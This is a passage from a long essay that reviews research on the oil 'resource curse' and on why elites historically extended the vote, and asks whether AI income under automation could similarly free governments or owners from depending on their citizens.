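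Andersen and Ross also tested other break years to check that their result didn't depend on the one they had picked. Oil had a clearly negative effect after any break they tested between 1982 and 1990, but the effect was fairly small. With a break in 1984, a large rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score by 4.7 points out of 100 over five years. With a break in 1980, it lowered the score by only one point. They think these figures are too low because they average dictatorships together with democracies, where oil may have no effect.

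The timing fits the theory, since rulers could hardly buy loyalty with oil money that went to foreign companies such as Exxon. But a lot else changed at about the same time. Elected governments replaced military rulers across much of Latin America in the 1980s, and communist governments fell in Eastern Europe at the end of the decade. Oil money may have mattered more once dictators everywhere were under pressure to give up power. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change.

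Missing data explains some of the disagreement. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, and most researchers drop any case with a gap in its figures. *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (Lall 2017) found that dropping these cases had removed two-thirds of the possible observations from Haber and Menaldo's main analysis. The losses included data on 33 oil-producing dictatorships, including every major producer that had never democratised.

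Lall filled the gaps using multiple imputation, which estimates each missing figure many times from the available figures, repeats the analysis with each set of estimates, and combines the results. The estimates can be wrong, but the method accounts for their uncertainty. With the gaps filled, Haber and Menaldo's finding that oil went with more democracy disappeared, and the negative effect that Andersen and Ross found for the years after 1980 grew by more than a third.

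The same correction weakened the result of Ross's original study. His data had left out many dictatorships with little or no oil, which made oil look more harmful than it was. When Lall included them, the estimated effect of oil fell by about three-quarters, and it was no longer statistically significant once he accounted for differences between regions. Lall also reanalysed several other studies and concluded that the curse has existed only since governments took over their oil industries.

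Wiens and colleagues estimated how far oil income reduces a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy. They used the share of a country's income that came from oil, gas, coal and metals as a rough guide to how much its government relied on them. The table shows the effect they would expect from a permanent rise in that share in a dictatorship that otherwise had a 5% chance of being a democracy ten years later.

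| Kind of dictatorship | Chance with no rise | Chance if the share rises by a tenth | Chance if the share rises by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Egypt, with about 5% of income from resources | 5% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Like Saudi Arabia, with about 35% | 5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

These effects are large for countries like Saudi Arabia, but the estimates depend heavily on the model. Every country that got an average of at least a quarter of its income from resources was a dictatorship, so Wiens and colleagues had very little direct evidence about what makes such countries democratise.

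### When the oil runs down

If oil keeps dictators in power, they should be more likely to lose power when they have less oil. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) tested this in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a Center for Global Development working paper. They studied 36 countries where oil and gas production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then declined for at least ten years. They compared each country's score on V-Dem's polyarchy index, from ten years before the peak to twenty years after, with the general trend among the 36.

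Before the peak, a country's score moved in line with the trend. Over the next 15 years, it rose about 9 points relative to the trend, on an index rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries had gained. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980 and about 20 points in the six largest producers among them, though six countries are too few for a reliable figure.

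The changes in between roughly fit the rentier theory. Government revenue began to fall about a year after the peak, and after ten years it was lower by about 10% of national income. Protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive. Governments didn't respond with more violence, and after about a decade they used much less.

This is better evidence than simply comparing oil states with other countries. Reverse causation is less of a worry because countries becoming more democratic usually attract more oil investment. The exact year of a peak also depends partly on geology and on decisions about hundreds of wells, so governments can't easily predict it.

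Another event, such as a coup or a war, could still have coincided with a peak. Andersen and colleagues identified 13 countries where this may have happened and found much the same result without them. But those 13 don't include Hungary, which had one of the largest gains. Hungary's dictatorship fell in 1989 along with others across the Soviet bloc, and oil can't have contributed much to that. The United States, which also had one of the largest gains, was never a rentier state. Leaving out any one country made little difference to the average, but these examples suggest that the figure of 33 out of 36 overstates the case.

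Falling oil prices seem to threaten dictators less than falling production does. The price of oil dropped from about $37 a barrel in 1980 to under $20 in the second half of the decade. Vlaskamp (2025), in *Pathways to instability*, looked at how this affected 29 oil-rich countries. Some became unstable, while others were barely affected. The unstable ones relied heavily on oil but had little of it per person, and they also had extensive patronage, fairly generous public services or considerable political freedom. Vlaskamp also cites research finding that oil dictatorships usually survive a price slump, and that when one collapses, another dictatorship tends to replace it.

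The two findings are compatible. A ruler who expects prices to recover can borrow or spend savings in the meantime, but neither will work for long if the oil is running out.

### The countries that survived to be counted

Smith and Waldner accept that oil affects politics, but they doubt that its effect is the same everywhere. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democracies while those in the Middle East have remained autocratic. Most in Africa made some progress towards democracy, then stalled or went backwards. South-East Asia was split between countries that democratised, such as Indonesia, and lasting dictatorships. They argue that if oil had a strong effect of its own, that effect shouldn't vary so much by region. They think a ruler's base of support and the way the dictatorship is organised matter more.

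Smith and Waldner also think oil may sometimes help democracy. They find signs that it helped new democracies survive in some regions as democracy spread worldwide in the late twentieth century. Terry Lynn Karl, a political scientist who studied Venezuela, argued that oil wealth had helped to end military rule there and then paid for decades of stable democracy.

Their most original argument is about territories that never became independent countries. In the early twentieth century, the Arabian Peninsula had many small territories with their own rulers. In some places, oil gave outside powers, especially Britain, a reason to protect a small ruler from larger neighbours. Some of these territories became independent states, such as Qatar, while others became part of Saudi Arabia or another larger country.

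This can make oil look as if it preserves dictatorship even when it doesn't. Suppose there are ten small monarchies, five with oil and five without, and none would ever have become a democracy. The five with oil survive as separate countries, and larger neighbours take over the other five. A researcher who looks at today's countries will find five lasting monarchies with oil and none without it. The researcher could wrongly conclude that oil kept the monarchs in power, because the monarchies that would have stayed undemocratic without oil are missing from the data.

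Statisticians call this survivorship bias. In a separate article, *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, Waldner and Smith report that oil has a negligible effect on the survival of dictatorships once they correct for this bias. Brunei may have a similar history outside the Middle East. It stayed out of Malaysia in 1963, partly to keep control of its oil, and is still an absolute monarchy. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* traces the connection between its oil and its political system to colonial rule.

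The Arabian Peninsula matters a lot to Ross's results. When he accounted for the Peninsula and sub-Saharan Africa separately, his estimate of oil's harm to democracy fell by nearly two-thirds, although it remained statistically significant.

The correction isn't decisive. It requires assumptions about how countries that never existed would have been governed. It also treats oil's role in keeping Qatar independent as a distortion, but someone living in Qatar might reasonably say that oil is why they live under an emir who owns the state's main source of income. And survivorship doesn't easily explain why countries became more democratic after their oil production peaked. Andersen and colleagues repeated that analysis without their most and least democratic countries, which excluded Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman, and got almost the same result. The curse is probably strongest in the Gulf, but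 it probably exists in a weaker form elsewhere too.

### What oil does to democracies

Wiens and colleagues found that greater dependence on natural resources had no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survived. They think this is because citizens of a democracy can watch how the government spends the money and remove the government if it tries to escape their control. Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States all had well-established institutions before they discovered large amounts of oil.

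Other researchers have found that oil does endanger democracies. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross argued that oil helps whoever is already in office. It protects dictators, and it can give an elected leader the money to cut taxes, raise spending and become popular enough to dismantle the limits on their power. Lall reproduced his results and found that between 1980 and 2006, democracies with more oil income per person were more likely to become dictatorships. Lall also found that income from state-owned companies, which in oil states is mostly oil money, made democracies less stable.

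Ross's figures, as reproduced by Lall, imply that ten times as much oil income per person would raise the odds of a democracy breaking down in any one year by about 30% in poorer democracies and about 35% in richer ones. The effect was statistically significant only below an income of about $5,000 per person. Richer democracies so rarely break down that the estimate for them is much less certain, and the true effect on their odds could be anything from a fall of about 40% to almost a tripling. The results therefore don't show that oil endangers only poor democracies, though they are often summarised that way.

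The risk of a rich democracy breaking down is low, but tripling it would matter over several decades. If a rich democracy had a 0.1% chance of breaking down each year, tripling that chance would raise the likelihood of a breakdown within fifty years from about 5% to about 14%.

A democracy can also get worse without collapsing. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe compared American states as far back as the late 1920s and found that those with more oil and coal had lower taxes and governors who won by larger margins. This happened in a rich democracy where private companies own the oil, so the government never received most of the money. None of these states became a dictatorship, partly because they all had to follow the federal constitution and answer to federal courts. But less competitive elections gave voters less control over their governors.

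There is less evidence of this kind from national governments. Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon studied 46 African countries and found that those more dependent on natural resources were more likely to become less democratic between 1994 and 1998. Many of these countries had held their first competitive elections only a few years earlier, so the study is weak evidence about countries where democracy is older.

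Smith and Waldner, among the strongest critics of the political resource curse theory, acknowledge that most published research supports some version of it. Ross, the theory's best-known defender, wrote in an earlier review, *Politics of the resource curse*, that only a handful of studies considered the curse an illusion. The most widely supported version is now much narrower than the one Ross tested in 2001. Most specialists accept that since about 1980, large oil revenues under government control have helped existing dictatorships survive. They still disagree about how large this effect is outside the Gulf and whether oil harms democracies at all.

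That second disagreement matters most for AI. The better-supported finding suggests that AI income could help the Chinese government stay in power. But many leading AI companies are in the United States, and most other rich countries that might soon receive a lot of AI income are also democracies. For these countries, the important question is whether a working democracy can survive a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens.

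Wiens and colleagues' answer is encouraging, but the democracies they studied got fairly little of their income from resources. All the highly dependent countries in their data were dictatorships. Under full automation, the owners of machines might receive most of a country's income. If a democratic government came to depend on that money as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, it would be more dependent than any democracy in their data had been for long.

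## Why oil harms some governments more than others, and whether AI income is like oil income

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why oil seems to damage some democracies but not others. Towns within one country are easier to compare, because they share a constitution, a legal system and a national press.

### Oil money in Brazilian towns

Brazil has come close to handing out oil money at random. Since 1997 it has been required by law to share offshore oil royalties among municipalities according to the wells' locations, the world price of oil and each municipality's population. Officials determine which municipalities qualify by drawing lines out to sea from the coast, and mayors can't influence any part of the formula. Brazil's oil output more than doubled between 1996 and 2012, and the typical municipality's royalties tripled in real terms as prices soared after 2003.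 The wells are hundreds of miles offshore, and a single port handles nearly all the work of supplying them, so most municipalities got the money without any new jobs or businesses.

In *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) used this formula to test whether oil money helped mayors stay in office in 939 municipalities over four elections from 2000 to 2012. They expected the money to help only where councils, courts and auditors were too weak to stop a mayor from misusing it. They roughly measured the strength of these institutions by the share of local income that each municipality collected in tax in 2000, since a town hall that can collect property tax is usually competent in other ways.

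Mayors won re-election in about 30% of the elections. In municipalities with weak tax collection (one standard deviation below average), a rise of one standard deviation in royalties increased a mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points. The same rise had no detectable effect where tax collection was one standard deviation above average. Royalties helped mayors in the roughly 60% of sampled municipalities that collected less than about 4% of local income in tax. These effects are modest, because one standard deviation in royalties is roughly a seventyfold increase. Doubling royalties in a municipality with weak tax collection would raise its mayor's chance of re-election by only about one percentage point.

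The mayors seem to have used the money to trade jobs and favours for votes. In the municipalities with the weakest tax collection, a 10% rise in royalties increased spending on salaries and running costs by about 0.5% and the number of municipal employees per resident by 0.25%. Turnout also rose. In a 2010 survey, residents of weak municipalities with more oil money were more likely to say that a candidate or party had offered them something for their vote. Bhavnani and colleagues found no sign that voters rewarded better services, since weak municipalities didn't put more of the money into health and education than strong ones. The money also didn't reduce the number of candidates.

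Brazilian mayors lose reelection unusually often, so a little more job security might not be harmful in itself. Unlike national governments, they also answer to a higher authority. In 2013, the federal government required municipalities to spend royalties on schools and health care.

Tax collection is also an ambiguous measure. Where it is low, the town hall may be weak, but residents may also care less about how public money is spent because they pay little tax. Bhavnani and colleagues got a similar result when they instead used the number of local councils that let residents oversee schools, policing and planning, which suggests that oversight matters. But their data on those councils start after the oil money had begun to arrive.

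### Do taxpayers demand more of governments?

If paying tax makes people more watchful, a government funded by AI income instead of taxes would face less scrutiny. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) tested whether paying tax has this effect, with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. One group paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls, such as oil money and central government grants.

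People in the tax group were about five percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and six points more likely to send a postcard expressing dissatisfaction with the district's leader. They were no more likely to take part in politics overall. When people learned how the district spent its money, the difference between the groups disappeared, because the windfall group disliked waste just as much as the tax group did.

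A real tax had a larger effect in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga launched its first citywide property tax campaign and randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods tax collectors would visit. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) found that the visits raised the share of owners paying the tax from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points, or 31%, more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government. Taking part cost the average participant about as much as their household earned in a day.

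Being registered as a taxpayer made people more likely to take part, but those who paid the tax were no more likely to do so than those who didn't. Weigel thinks the best explanation is bargaining, since people who owed the tax could refuse to pay until the government did something for them. One resident complained about erosion in the neighbourhood and asked, "so why should we pay?" But this was the first tax most of these people had faced, and the ICTD, a tax research centre, points out that the effect might fade as they got used to it. Three-quarters of the people at the meetings were men.

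Weigel's result supports the pessimists, because people demanded more when they had something to withhold. If a government taxed only AI companies, ordinary citizens would have no tax to withhold. Sjursen (2023), in *Accountability and taxation*, found that tax made people demand more accountability only if they had earned the money by working and had held it before paying. Neither would be true of AI income. Experiments by De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues suggest that people also demand less when they don't notice a tax, such as one included in shop prices, than when they do. Most people would hardly notice a tax on data centres.

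But people can also demand accountability for public money that didn't come from their taxes. In *Taxation without Representation?*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues found that roughly half of participants in Ghana and Uganda would sign a petition and donate money to have public spending scrutinised, whether that spending was funded by tax, oil or foreign aid. A later paper, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, suggests that this is partly because people there feel that all public money belongs to them. *Owning It* found that people with a stronger sense of ownership demanded more of their government. If a sense of ownership is what matters, campaigners might be able to create it for AI income, perhaps through a yearly payment like the one Alaska makes to its residents from its oil fund.

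A sense of ownership may be hard to create. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, tried to create it with messages to people in Peruvian villages that receive fees from mining. The messages made people feel slightly more ownership of local taxes but not of the mining money. People who felt more ownership intended to watch the local government more closely, but they didn't do anything that took much effort. Among people who sent the mayor a message, those who had heard that the budget came from taxes were more likely to ask for something for themselves.

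All these experiments measure what citizens demand, but not whether a government has to give in, which depends on what citizens can do if it refuses.

### Norway, Kuwait and Guyana

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it discovered large amounts of oil in the late 1960s. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, whose account Bhavnani and colleagues cite, thinks its existing institutions protected it. Officials already had routine ways to settle disputes and correct bad policies, and they could limit attempts to grab the oil money. The country was also rich enough that the government didn't urgently need new income. Norway has since saved much of the oil money in a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

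Norwegians kept working and paying high taxes, so their government still needed them. Norway's success is good evidence that a capable democracy can manage a windfall, but much weaker evidence about a democracy that no longer needs its citizens' work.

Oil pays for nearly everything the Kuwaiti state does. Kuwait also had an elected parliament for most of the six decades after 1963, and its members often challenged ministers. The emir dissolved it in May 2024. In September 2026, the country's highest court sentenced several former members to prison for offences such as spreading false news and challenging the emir's powers, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights in *Kuwait* (2026). Some of the cases were about tweets that criticised compulsory fingerprint and face scans. In August the government also took away naturalised citizens' right to vote or stand for parliament, as the Arab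 Times reported in *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026).

Kuwaitis have little economic leverage over their rulers. Between 80% and 90% of employed Kuwaitis work for the state, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. An earlier emir suspended parliament in 1986 and agreed to restore it only in 1990, after Iraq had invaded and he needed his people's support in exile. This fits the theory that rulers share power when they need people. But a lack of oil doesn't protect a parliament either. Jordan has hardly any oil, and its king ruled without a parliament from 2001 to 2003.

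Guyana may be a better test of how sudden wealth affects a democracy. In 2015, ExxonMobil discovered oil off the coast of this South American country of about 800,000 people, and production began in late 2019. National income per person has since tripled. Oil now provides over 37% of government revenue, and the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025.

Guyana's democracy got worse just before the oil money arrived. The government lost a vote of no confidence in December 2018, which required it to hold an election, but it delayed that election for over a year. After it lost the election in March 2020, officials who supported it tried to change the results, and the president refused to concede for five months.

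*Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) concludes that oil wasn't the main cause. The governing party had rigged elections decades earlier, when there was no oil. Guyanese voters divide largely along ethnic lines, and the party with the most votes takes the presidency, so losing an election can mean losing all power. Most of the politicians, officials and experts Swenson and Schmoll interviewed thought oil had at most given the government an extra reason to hold on to power. The study also found little sign of the usual effects of oil money. Police spending grew more slowly than the budget as a whole, and the share of workers in public jobs rose only from 22% to 23%.

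The figures on public jobs end in early 2021, little more than a year after production began, so they are weak evidence about the boom. Since then the government has loosened the limits on spending oil money, abolished university tuition fees, cut electricity bills and announced a cash grant. President Irfaan Ali won re-election in 2025, and his party increased its majority. Based on the Brazilian results, we would expect this where checks on the government are weak. But voters may have rewarded the government for giving them what they wanted, as they are supposed to do in a democracy.

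Guyana also shows why legal limits on spending may offer little protection. It set up a fund in 2019 to keep politicians from spending the oil money too freely, but two years later a new government used its majority in parliament to rewrite the rules. Swenson and Schmoll quote an older study, which said such funds "may work only when they are not needed".

### Who would receive the money

Oil has helped dictators mainly since governments took control of it, but private companies own most of the AI industry. An American president can't spend an AI company's profits the way the Saudi king can spend oil money. Congress would first have to agree to tax the company.

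This makes AI income safer than oil income in one way, because a ruler would find it harder to rely on the money without anyone else's agreement. Some researchers also argue that private ownership of oil leads to better rules, since governments and companies have to negotiate them. But most citizens aren't part of those negotiations. In Guyana, according to Swenson and Schmoll, the oil companies took about 85.5% of the main project's revenue up to 2021. Successive governments have refused to reopen the contract for fear of deterring other investors. Anger about the deal helped a new party come second in the 2025 election, even though the United States had imposed sanctions on its leader for bribery and tax evasion.

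If a few AI companies paid most of a country's tax, they would have the leverage over the government that taxpayers used to have. We can learn little about this danger from research on oil states, because that research is mostly about rulers who control the money. The research would be much more relevant if a government nationalised its AI industry, or controlled it closely enough to spend its profits.

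### Whether the assets could leave

Data centres, like oil fields, are hard to move, but a company can copy a trained AI model to another country in hours.

That gives AI companies a way to resist a ruler who threatens to seize their profits. It would work just as well against voters who tried to tax the companies to pay for pensions.

A data centre also loses value much faster than an oil field. Its chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, and replacing them takes money and often foreign suppliers. A ruler who seized a data centre might therefore get good income from it only briefly. This is a safeguard as long as no single country can make everything a data centre needs. It would weaken if machines could build better machines from local materials.

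### Staff, customers and police

Oil states need some skilled workers, but they can hire them from abroad, and they sell most of their oil to foreigners. Their rulers can therefore earn a fortune even if their people lack the education to work in the industry and the money to buy its products.

AI companies currently depend on people much more than oil producers do. They compete for researchers who could leave for a rival, and they sell to businesses and individuals who could switch to another system. This makes AI income less like oil income, and the difference would probably last while automation was only partial. Under full automation, AI could do the researchers' work. Companies would still need customers, but these might mostly be other companies, governments and a few rich owners. Ordinary people would matter as customers only if they had money from a source other than work.

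AI might also provide for people more directly than oil does. Most oil states sell their oil abroad and then decide how much of the money to share. If AI makes medical advice or housing very cheap, people could benefit without waiting for the government to share its income. That would improve living standards, but it wouldn't give people any more power to remove their government.

The most worrying difference is that oil can only pay for police and officials, whereas AI might replace them. The Shah of Iran's expensive army didn't save him in 1979, because its commanders declared it neutral. Guyana's budget has grown much larger, but its police still can't control ordinary crime, so they would struggle to suppress a large opposition movement. AI surveillance and automated policing might free rulers from depending on the loyalty and competence of their security forces. AI might also let rulers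 dismiss the officials who now receive a share of the country's oil wealth through their public jobs.

### Starting as a democracy

Many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are already democracies. The Brazilian study and Norway's history both suggest that institutions can keep a windfall from doing much political damage if they are already strong when the money arrives.

This is less comforting if institutions are already weakening. In the United States, Congress has become much less able to restrain the president. An American government with a large new income might therefore behave less like Norway's than the country's wealth and long history of elections suggest.

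Outside pressure can also help protect democracy. In Guyana, the Caribbean Court of Justice ruled against the government in 2020, neighbouring countries pressed the president to concede, and the United States imposed travel bans on people who had undermined the election. A small country that depends on others can hardly ignore such pressure. If an American or Chinese government got most of its income from AI, nobody could put comparable pressure on it, and other countries might depend on it for their own AI.

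### How large the income would be

The governments of Norway and Guyana get a large part of their revenue from oil, but most people there still earn a living from other work. In the early 1980s, oil rents made up around 70% of national income in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, according to Vlaskamp. A fully automated democracy might depend on machines at least as heavily as those two countries depended on oil.

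Oil stays profitable because only some places have it. If competition kept AI companies' profits low, governments would have less to collect, and AI income would look much less like oil income even in a fully automated economy. The comparison is closest if a few companies keep a large lead.

### Which findings apply to AI

The finding that oil income helps dictators survive probably applies to AI income wherever a dictator controls it. AI may pose a greater danger than oil, because dictators with oil income still need soldiers and officials who will obey them, and AI could reduce that need.

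The Brazilian finding probably applies to democracies with weak checks on their leaders, at least early in an AI boom. A government with a sudden surplus could use it to hire supporters or send voters money just before an election. As in Brazil, this might make the government harder to beat even though elections continue.

The encouraging results from established democracies apply only while AI income is moderate and most people still work and pay tax. Norway's institutions worked well under similar conditions with oil income, but nobody knows whether they would have worked as well if Norwegians had lost the ability to strike or withhold taxes.

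The finding that countries become more democratic as their oil runs out is the least likely to apply to AI income, because AI doesn't run out as an oil field does. Citizens therefore couldn't count on their government eventually needing their taxes again. A country's AI income could still fall if a rival built something better, and Vlaskamp's research suggests that a sudden fall might destabilise a government that relied on that income.

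## Did people win the vote because rulers needed workers and soldiers?

The pessimists claim that rulers share power mainly with people they need. We can test this against the history of countries where elites who had governed alone agreed to share power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Oil states are weaker evidence because most never had a broad franchise, so we can't learn much from them about why rulers grant one.

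### The commitment problem

Poor voters can elect a government that taxes the rich, so it is puzzling that the rich ever let them vote. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) offers the best-known explanation, which is that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution.

Elites facing serious unrest can repress it, pay people off or extend the franchise. Paying people off is usually cheaper for the rich than letting them vote, but people have good reason to distrust the offer. They can threaten the rich only some of the time, perhaps after a bad harvest or a lost war, and once the threat passes, the rich can stop paying. This is the commitment problem. The powerful struggle to make a promise others can rely on when they could later break it with little consequence. The vote helps solve this problem because poor voters can set taxes in quiet years too.

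Suppose the most the poor can get from the rich is 10 a year, and they value each year's money at 90% of the previous year's. If they have the vote, they get 10 every year, which is worth 100 to them today. If they don't, they get 10 now and another 10 only in the years when they are dangerous:

*value of being paid off = 10 + 90 × chance of being dangerous in any later year*

If the poor are dangerous one year in ten, being paid off is worth 19 to them. If they think a revolution would be worth 50, payments won't stop them from revolting, but the vote will. If they are dangerous eight years in ten, being paid off is worth 82 to them, more than a revolution, so the rich can avoid both revolution and democracy.

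A workers' movement that is a constant threat may be less likely to win the vote than one that is an occasional threat. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, gave workers a welfare state under Bismarck but became a democracy only after its defeat in the First World War. Before then, German men could elect a parliament, but it couldn't appoint ministers.

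At the other extreme, if the poor are never dangerous, the rich in this model pay them nothing. That outcome is bleaker than a future where people are comfortable but powerless.

### An illustration with two economies

The figures below are invented. They show what an elite that currently governs alone would pay for each choice.

| | Industrial economy | Automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
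| Cost of refusing the vote (strikes and repression) | 20 | 3 |
| Cost of a comfortable allowance for everyone | Not a believable promise | 15 |
| Cost of granting the vote (taxes) | 15 | 300 |

The industrial elite grant the vote because granting it costs 15 and refusing costs 20. The automated elite can refuse the vote and pay everyone an allowance for 18, which is much less than 300. People then live far better than they did in the industrial economy but have no say in how the country is run.

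The table leaves out the elite's motive for paying the allowance. An elite that cared only about money would refuse the vote, at a cost of 3, and pay no allowance. The automated elite might pay one out of compassion or religious duty, or because they dislike living near misery, but nobody could make them continue. A law promising everyone a yearly dividend would have the same weakness if the elite could repeal it.

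The result also depends on what voters would demand. If they wanted only the allowance, granting the vote would cost 15, and an elite already willing to pay the allowance would save 3 by holding elections. Voters might therefore offer to limit taxes, as Altman's proposed constitutional amendment would. But voters have a commitment problem too, because a later majority could remove the limit.

The elite would refuse the vote even if repression weren't cheap. If refusing still cost 20% of output, as it did in the industrial economy, they would lose 200 by refusing the vote and 300 by granting it. If the majority also took the same share as before, 15%, granting the vote would cost the elite only 150, so they would grant it.

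Finally, the illustration treats the elite as one person who values every pound equally. Przeworski and Limongi's argument about rich countries implies that owners who would still have 700 after tax might not think the other 300 worth fighting for. They might also disagree about which of them should rule.

### Riots and reform in Britain

Britain widened its franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced the first of these reforms in 1831, he told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Politicians say such things to win over nervous colleagues, so his words don't prove that fear of revolution was the real reason for the reform.

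Aidt and Franck (2015) tested whether fear of revolution changed how people voted in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, in which crowds burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their work. The riots spread through much of southern and eastern England before ending in the spring of 1831. They fell almost entirely between two general elections, the second of which was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform.

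Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Accounting for how each constituency had voted before, they found that each extra riot nearby raised the share of seats won by the pro-reform Whigs and Radicals by 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies a rise of about 4.5 points. The share actually rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, so the riots would explain about a third of the increase. Aidt and Franck put the figure at about half, and some of their other methods suggest that the riots could explain all of it.

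Riots more than 50 km away had no clear effect. The riots also did not predict how constituencies had voted in 1830, before most of the riots happened. This makes it less likely that labourers simply rioted in places that already favoured reform.

But the labourers didn't get the vote. Fear of the poor had helped the middle class win it instead. The 1832 Act gave the vote mainly to better-off householders and tenants, and raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. Most rural labourers had to wait until 1884.

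Members of Parliament seem to have cared less about the riots than voters did. The House of Commons first approved the reform in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform were important in that vote. Some members also had a selfish reason to support the reform, because their counties would gain seats. Violence in towns influenced members somewhat, but violence in the countryside did not.

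Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* similarly reports that in Africa, riots provoked by drought raised the chance of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Governments don't cause droughts, so reverse causation is unlikely, but a drought might also weaken a government by reducing its income.

These studies are about fear of violence, and people can be violent even if nobody needs their work. The Swing rioters were dangerous when machines were reducing the need for their labor. If violence won people the vote, automated policing would threaten democracy more than automated factories would.

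### Strikes and industrial workers

We can test whether work itself gives people leverage by comparing protesters who could halt production with protesters who couldn't. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, recorded which social group dominated each major anti-government movement worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was most likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers, and this result held up well when they accounted for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Their summary for general readers, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), adds that movements dominated by peasants rarely led to democratic reform.

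In the Arab Spring, organised labour was part of the broad coalition behind Tunisia's transition to democracy, while Egypt's movement drew mainly on urban professionals and failed. But workers may be more likely to rise up when a dictatorship already looks weak, which would make their movements seem more effective than they are.

Dahlum and colleagues think industrial workers succeed partly because they can coordinate through unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties. People without jobs could still build organisations like these, but they couldn't go on strike.

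The sociologist Adaner Usmani thinks elites' dependence on workers mattered most. In Marxist Sociology's *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019), he summarises his research on dozens of countries over the past 150 years. He measured workers' capacity to disrupt the economy by the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport. As that share grew, countries tended to become more democratic. Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson, Usmani thinks elites gave way more because workers could stop the work that made elites rich than because of the risk of a sudden rebellion.

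If Usmani is right, full automation would remove the kind of leverage that did most to spread democracy. But cities, schools and newspapers usually grow along with factories and railways, so it is hard to tell how much of democracy's spread came from the power to strike.

Even a very strong union can lose. Solidarity, the Polish trade union, had about ten million members in 1981, when the government declared martial law and banned it. In 1989, after new strikes, Solidarity won partly free elections. Polish industry needed its workers both times. The most important difference was that the Soviet Union was no longer willing to use force to keep Poland's communists in power.

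### Landowners who needed workers

Needing workers can also be a reason to deny them the vote. Albertus's *Landowners and Democracy* lists several reasons why large landowners have usually opposed democracy. They can't hide land from tax collectors, and they fear that a secret ballot and a free press would make it harder to tell their workers how to vote. Landowners who rely on cheap labour also want to stop workers from moving away or demanding higher pay.

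Samuels and Thomson (2020), in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?*, asked what happened when machines replaced those workers. They compared each country with its own past, mostly between 1960 and 2000, and measured mechanization by tractors per hectare of arable land. In their simplest model, a one-standard-deviation rise in tractors per hectare went with a 16-point rise in a country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The link was about 40% weaker after they accounted for income and how democratic the surrounding region was. It weakened further, and became less reliable, when they accounted for worldwide changes over time.

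Samuels and Thomson argue that landowners who no longer need many workers no longer need a dictatorship to control their workers. In the United States, machines harvested 42% of the South's cotton in 1960 and nearly all of it by the end of the decade. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Samuels and Thomson think mechanization led planters to fight less fiercely against the civil rights movement, which other people had built.

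Black southerners gained real voting rights just as southern farms stopped needing so many of them, which does not fit the simplest version of the pessimists' argument. But farm workers who lost their jobs could often move to cities where other employers needed them, and under full automation there would be no such employers. The planters had also wanted to control their workers, and machines made that control unnecessary. The owners of automated factories would worry more about taxes, which they would owe however few workers they employed.

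### Soldiers and voters

Armies may have given ordinary men a different kind of leverage. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied the size of armies in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They concluded that armies grew so large mainly because railways could move and supply millions of soldiers, and they found little sign that the French Revolution was a turning point. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made mass armies less useful. The era of mass armies was therefore limited, and most men in Europe won the vote during it.

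These data are about soldiers and not voting rights, so they don't show that the need for soldiers led rulers to extend the vote. But von Knebel notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. Wars also forced governments to raise taxes, which gave taxpayers a reason to demand the vote in return.

In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or 20 who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was still drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam.

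Rulers have also raised huge armies without giving soldiers any political power. The Soviet Union mobilised tens of millions of people in the Second World War and did not hold a free national election until 1989. About a million Black Americans served in the same war, and many of them returned to southern states that still kept them from voting.

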